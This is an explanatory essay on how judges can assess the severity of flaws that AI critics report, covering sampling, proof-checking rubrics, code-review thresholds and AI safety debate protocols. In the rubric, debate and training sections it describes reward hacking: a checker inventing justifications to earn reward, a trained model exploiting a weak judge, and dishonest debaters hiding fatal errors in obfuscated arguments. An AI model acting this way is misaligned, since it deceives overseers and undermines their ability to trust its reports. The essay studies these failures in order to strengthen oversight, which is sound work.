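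A simple random sample can easily miss the most expensive failures. If 3 invoices in 10,000 are for more than $1 million, a random sample of 1,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Auditors deal with this by sampling in proportion to value, so a $1 million invoice is a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 one. The result estimates the share of the money the program misreads, which is closer to what a company cares about. But someone has to choose what to weight by. A hospital might weight its records by how ill the patients are, while its accountants might prefer the size of the bill.

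The judge also has to trust the sample. It helps if the judge draws it from the company's own records, since the critic then can't leave anything out. But the sample can still miss future cases, because last year's invoices don't include any from a supplier who signs up next month.

Failure rates are of little use when an attacker picks the input, as with FFmpeg's LucasArts decoder. Severity then depends on how hard it is to find and use a harmful file, which a sample of ordinary videos doesn't measure.

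### What a repair reveals

When a critic finds a gap in a proof, the natural test of its severity is to try to fill it and see how much else has to change, since a theorem has no ordinary inputs to sample.

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician working at Princeton, announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and it had been open for more than 350 years. That summer Nicholas Katz, who was checking the manuscript, asked about a step that Wiles turned out to be unable to justify. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and Wiles's method for obtaining it was incomplete.

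Experts agreed that the gap was real, but nobody knew whether it was fatal. When Wiles acknowledged it publicly in December, he expected to fix it soon. By the following September he had almost given up. Then he realised that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would work. He and Richard Taylor, his former student, completed the proof, which appeared in 1995.

The repair replaced the faulty method without changing the theorem. The gap therefore invalidated part of the 1993 manuscript but not its conclusion, and for more than a year even the best experts couldn't have graded the gap's severity correctly. A successful repair can settle how much a flaw matters, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the flaw is fatal, because the repair may be hard to find.

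AI has made confirmed gaps in proofs much easier to find. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a verification system called OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. After revisions, the main conclusions of all 11 papers still held. A judge who rejected every result with a confirmed mistake in its proof would have rejected all 11.

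In software, a critic can often write a repair for the flaw it reports. The judge can then count the changed lines and rerun the project's tests. If a ten-line repair fixes the problem and every other test still passes, the flaw is probably confined to one place.

However, the size of a repair measures how much work a flaw takes to fix, not how much harm it does if left alone. The double charge takes a few lines to fix and could cost customers money every day, while correcting a misspelt name might change thousands of lines and help nobody. The repair also needs checking because it can add a new flaw, as one of the fixes suggested to curl would have done.

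### Grading flaws by rubric

A judge can also ask the critic to grade flaws by fixed definitions. In Maaz and colleagues' study of Python bugs, a model picked out the important reports fairly well once it had a rubric. Several systems for checking mathematical proofs now grade flaws this way.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had language models check their own solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The checker divides problems in a proof into two kinds:

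- A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning. An example is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D.
- A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete.

After a critical error, the checker skips every later step that depends on it but still examines independent parts of the proof. After a justification gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and keeps checking. The report therefore gives the judge some idea of how much of the proof depends on each flawed step.

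The model revises its solution in response to the report, and the system accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. With any of three leading models from 2025, the system solved five of that year's six problems. Without it, the same models reached only 21% to 38% accuracy, even when each selected the best of its own 32 attempts.

Huang and Yang didn't measure how accurate the grades were. In their experience, the checker seldom missed critical errors, but some of the errors it called critical weren't critical, and some of the "gaps" it reported were steps that mathematicians would accept as written. They add that minor gaps may not be well defined, because what looks like a gap can be a concise argument. The definitions also don't settle a case like Wiles's, which involved a justification gap. Huang and Yang say that a major gap invalidates a proof if nobody can repair it,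 and in 1993 nobody knew whether Wiles's gap could be repaired.

### Checking the grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a checker to score each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound overall but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. At first they rewarded the checker for matching experts' scores, but they noticed that it could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the reasons.

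They therefore trained a second model to grade the checker's reports. This model assesses whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The checker's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where s′ is the checker's score, s is the expert's score, R_meta is the second model's grade for the report, and R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A checker that invents its reasons now loses reward even if its score is perfect.

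The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed about as accurate. The second model awarded those grades, and training had rewarded the checker for earning high ones, so part of the rise may only mean that the checker learned to fit the second model's grading. Experts' grading of the finished system's proofs is more independent evidence, though indirect. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human contestant scored 90.

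The rubric includes decisions about severity that the second model doesn't review. For example, a proof can't score 1 if it relies on a published result without proving that result. This rule may be sensible in a contest, but nearly every research paper would fail it.

Nie and colleagues provide the most useful numbers on sorting flaws by importance. One part of OSVerify searches a solution for as many possible errors as it can. Another then classifies each one as not real, minor or substantial, and a single substantial error is enough to reject the solution. They compared this with asking the same model about the whole solution 16 times and counting its votes. The table shows how many invalid solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

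| Problems | Voting on the whole solution | Sorting proposed errors | Sorting after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b as the model because it was relatively weak. It was evidently better at assessing one proposed error than a whole proof. These percentages are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the cut-offs using the same solutions they tested. They also measure verdicts on whole solutions, so they don't show how often the model mistook a minor error for a substantial one. Even after training, more than a third of the invalid research-level proofs passed.

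Adding more graders doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on their own verdicts about school mathematics problems, while limiting how much they could reason before answering. The share of answers the main model approved rose from 72% to 94%, although only about 20% were correct. When Zhou then required three models from different companies to agree, they still approved 55% of the wrong answers.

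Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging helped far more, cutting the share of wrong answers it approved from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge of severity could similarly rate a flaw from a bare description before seeing the critic's rating. The benefit would probably be smaller, because two severity ratings can differ without either being clearly wrong, unlike two answers to a school mathematics problem.

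### Reporting fewer flaws

A critic can spare the judge many decisions by reporting only flaws that are likely to be both real and important. Trębacz and colleagues took this approach with OpenAI's code reviewer. They accept that it will miss some bugs, because developers stop using a reviewer that is too noisy. Developers can give it written instructions to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between.

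According to Trębacz and colleagues, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, or 46% when OpenAI's cloud coding agent wrote all of the code. These figures are useful measures of importance because they depend on what people did, not on how anyone rated the flaw. But an author may accept a trivial suggestion because an AI system can make the change in seconds, or ignore a serious warning because they don't understand it.

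The approach also depends on severity. By Trębacz and colleagues' formula, a comment with probability p of being correct is worth making if its expected saving, pS, exceeds the cost of checking it, K, plus the expected damage from a false alarm, (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives

$$p > \frac{K+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If missing a bug would waste an hour, the critic should report it only if it is at least 37.5% likely to be real. If missing it would waste 100 hours, a 0.5% chance is enough. A critic that reports only the bugs it is confident in will therefore withhold some of the most valuable warnings. The critic must estimate the severity, S, to set the right threshold, and the judge never sees the estimates for comments that the critic withholds.

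A judge who receives no comments can't tell whether the critic found nothing or found something and considered it minor. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will start treating a clean review as a guarantee. One remedy would be to log the withheld comments and have someone inspect a random sample. OpenAI also uses separate checks when it trains coding models. It can let these checks be oversensitive because no person has to read the false alarms.

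### Letting a second AI dispute the rating

A second AI could also challenge the critic's severity ratings in a debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate before a human judge, who decides which side gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

They supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited (polynomial) time can check answers to problems in NP by reading a short proof. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The judge doesn't have to follow every line of play, because the debaters pick one line and the judge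 checks how it ends.

In a first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to choose the pixels.

A severity claim can be split up in a similar way. The claim that the double charge should delay tonight's release might depend on four smaller claims:

- Connections to the payment processor drop at least once a day.
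- The module retries the charge after a drop.
- The retry carries a new key.
- Nothing later in the system cancels the second charge.

The opponent picks the claim it thinks is weakest, perhaps the one about the key. The critic defends it by splitting it further, until the dispute is about two lines in a log that anyone can compare. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a complex code change that comes down to which version of a library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

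True claims can still add up to a misleading picture. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020 in experiments with human debaters, which they describe in *Debate update*. They responded by letting debaters also dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. An opponent could then accept that the program misread all three invoices and still deny that this shows a high failure rate. Debates with verified quotations also need to let opponents dispute what the quotations show.

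### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they couldn't solve, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error, without either side knowing where the error is.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has factored it. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. So the opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge has trouble telling the two cases apart.

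Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this particular trick. But as far as they could tell, they could build similar arguments about every physics question they had been studying, and those were much harder to spot.

Low severity ratings are especially hard to check, because a low rating means that no plausible route leads to serious harm. Suppose a debater lists 1,000 possible routes and explains why each is blocked, but one explanation is wrong. A judge who checks 20 explanations at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 correct explanations, just as they would if the rating were right.

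The debaters can't always solve this by writing out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long to write, even if the AI's own version is short.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different kind of debate to address this. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, without finding the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A person judges only the last claim. The prover gets a larger reward when the estimator's probabilities are further off, as long as the prover correctly predicts the direction of the error.

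Suppose that one of q claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 1/q and the prover gets very little reward. The prover therefore no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw is hidden from both sides.

The main theorem has two parts. In a debate with d levels of splitting:

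1. An honest prover can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, provided that it can answer every smaller question correctly and its argument is stable.
2. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance for error. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover.

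A prover can earn about as much as an honest prover only if it is almost always right. The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, if a conclusion needs the support of most published studies, and two-thirds support it, then ρ = 4.

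This definition favours high severity ratings. If a high rating needs only one route to harm and the critic has shown one, then an ε chance that the route fails gives at most an ε chance that the rating is wrong, so ρ = 1. (Defending the route itself may be less stable. If it has four links and all of them have to hold, ρ = 4 for that step.) If a low rating depends on 200 routes all being blocked, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the rating, and ρ = 200. A true low rating can therefore lose where a true high rating would win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is safer to reject unstable arguments, but a maintainer deciding which flaws to ignore often needs to rely on one.

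The guarantee has other limits. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so each step can include only a few. Repeatedly splitting the 200 routes in half keeps the steps small, but it takes eight rounds, and the guaranteed reward halves with each one. The second part of the theorem holds only on average over many questions, and the whole theorem assumes the person at the end is always right.

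An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify the rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. One debater splits a claim into smaller ones. The opponent then either disputes one of them or shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the first debater loses.

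Suppose a debater falsely claims that most papers in a field support a conclusion. If it says two-thirds support it, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must not be, so an opponent who picks one of them at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If it says 50 out of 99 support it, a single false claim could create the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The new rules therefore don't allow the second argument.

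Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question individually, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box, obtaining them without using any knowledge of how people reach them. Better-designed rules of this kind therefore can't remove the difficulty of defending low ratings.

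### Training models to debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind by training a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. When the judge saw only the answers, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

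In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which impressed the weak judge. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they concede that the limit can keep the critic from making its case clearly. A limit like this could be a particular problem in disputes about severity, because showing that nothing serious will happen usually takes more words than describing one disaster.

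The judge in this experiment only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which also used tasks with definite answers, suggests confirming in advance that the critic is more accurate than the judge. That check is hard for severity because there is seldom an answer key. Neither experiment shows whether debate would improve severity ratings.

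### Does the judgment shrink or move?

Optimists think these methods leave the judge with easier and easier questions. Someone who can't assess a billing module may still be able to compare two keys in a log. The OSVerify results support this, since the same model was much better at assessing specific errors than whole proofs.

Some choices, like how to build the copy or draw the sample, will still need an expert. But an expert can make them once, before anyone knows which flaws the critic will find, and reuse them for thousands of critiques. Making these choices in advance also makes it harder for a critic to tailor the evidence. Some of the remaining questions don't need an expert. For example, customers know better than engineers how much they would mind being charged twice.

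Pessimists reply that the hard part of the judgment has only moved, because to decide whether a copy of the billing system is realistic, the judge has to know which differences from the real system matter, which is another question about severity. Someone who doesn't know that the processor discards old keys won't think to check the retry delay. An expert who makes these choices in advance can't anticipate every kind of flaw, and a critic that searches for long enough may find the cases where the copy is wrong.

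Barnes and Christiano give a deeper reason for pessimism. They think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from long experience and concepts the layperson lacks. A maintainer who has read thousands of bug reports may correctly sense that a new one is trivial without being able to prove it. Recchia and colleagues raise the related worry that debate could reward the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more likely to be true.

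Some people conclude that judges have to learn the subject. The best argument for this is that one new concept can replace many long explanations. A judge who understands that controlling an e-mail address often means controlling an account can assess many related flaws without a new demonstration each time. They will also know which questions to ask about a flaw that no rubric covers.

Reading a debate may not be enough to teach this. Carro and colleagues tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a related question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Proper teaching might work better, but it takes time, and a critic doing the teaching could choose examples that favour its own view. If a subject is beyond any person, a judge can't learn it, and breaking the question into smaller ones may be the only option.

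Each side is probably right about some flaws. The double charge depends on a few facts that an engineer could list in an afternoon, and most of them are easy for someone else to check. The claim that nothing in a large system can cause serious harm depends on thousands of facts. Li and colleagues' result means that a judge who can only check these one at a time would have to check most of them.
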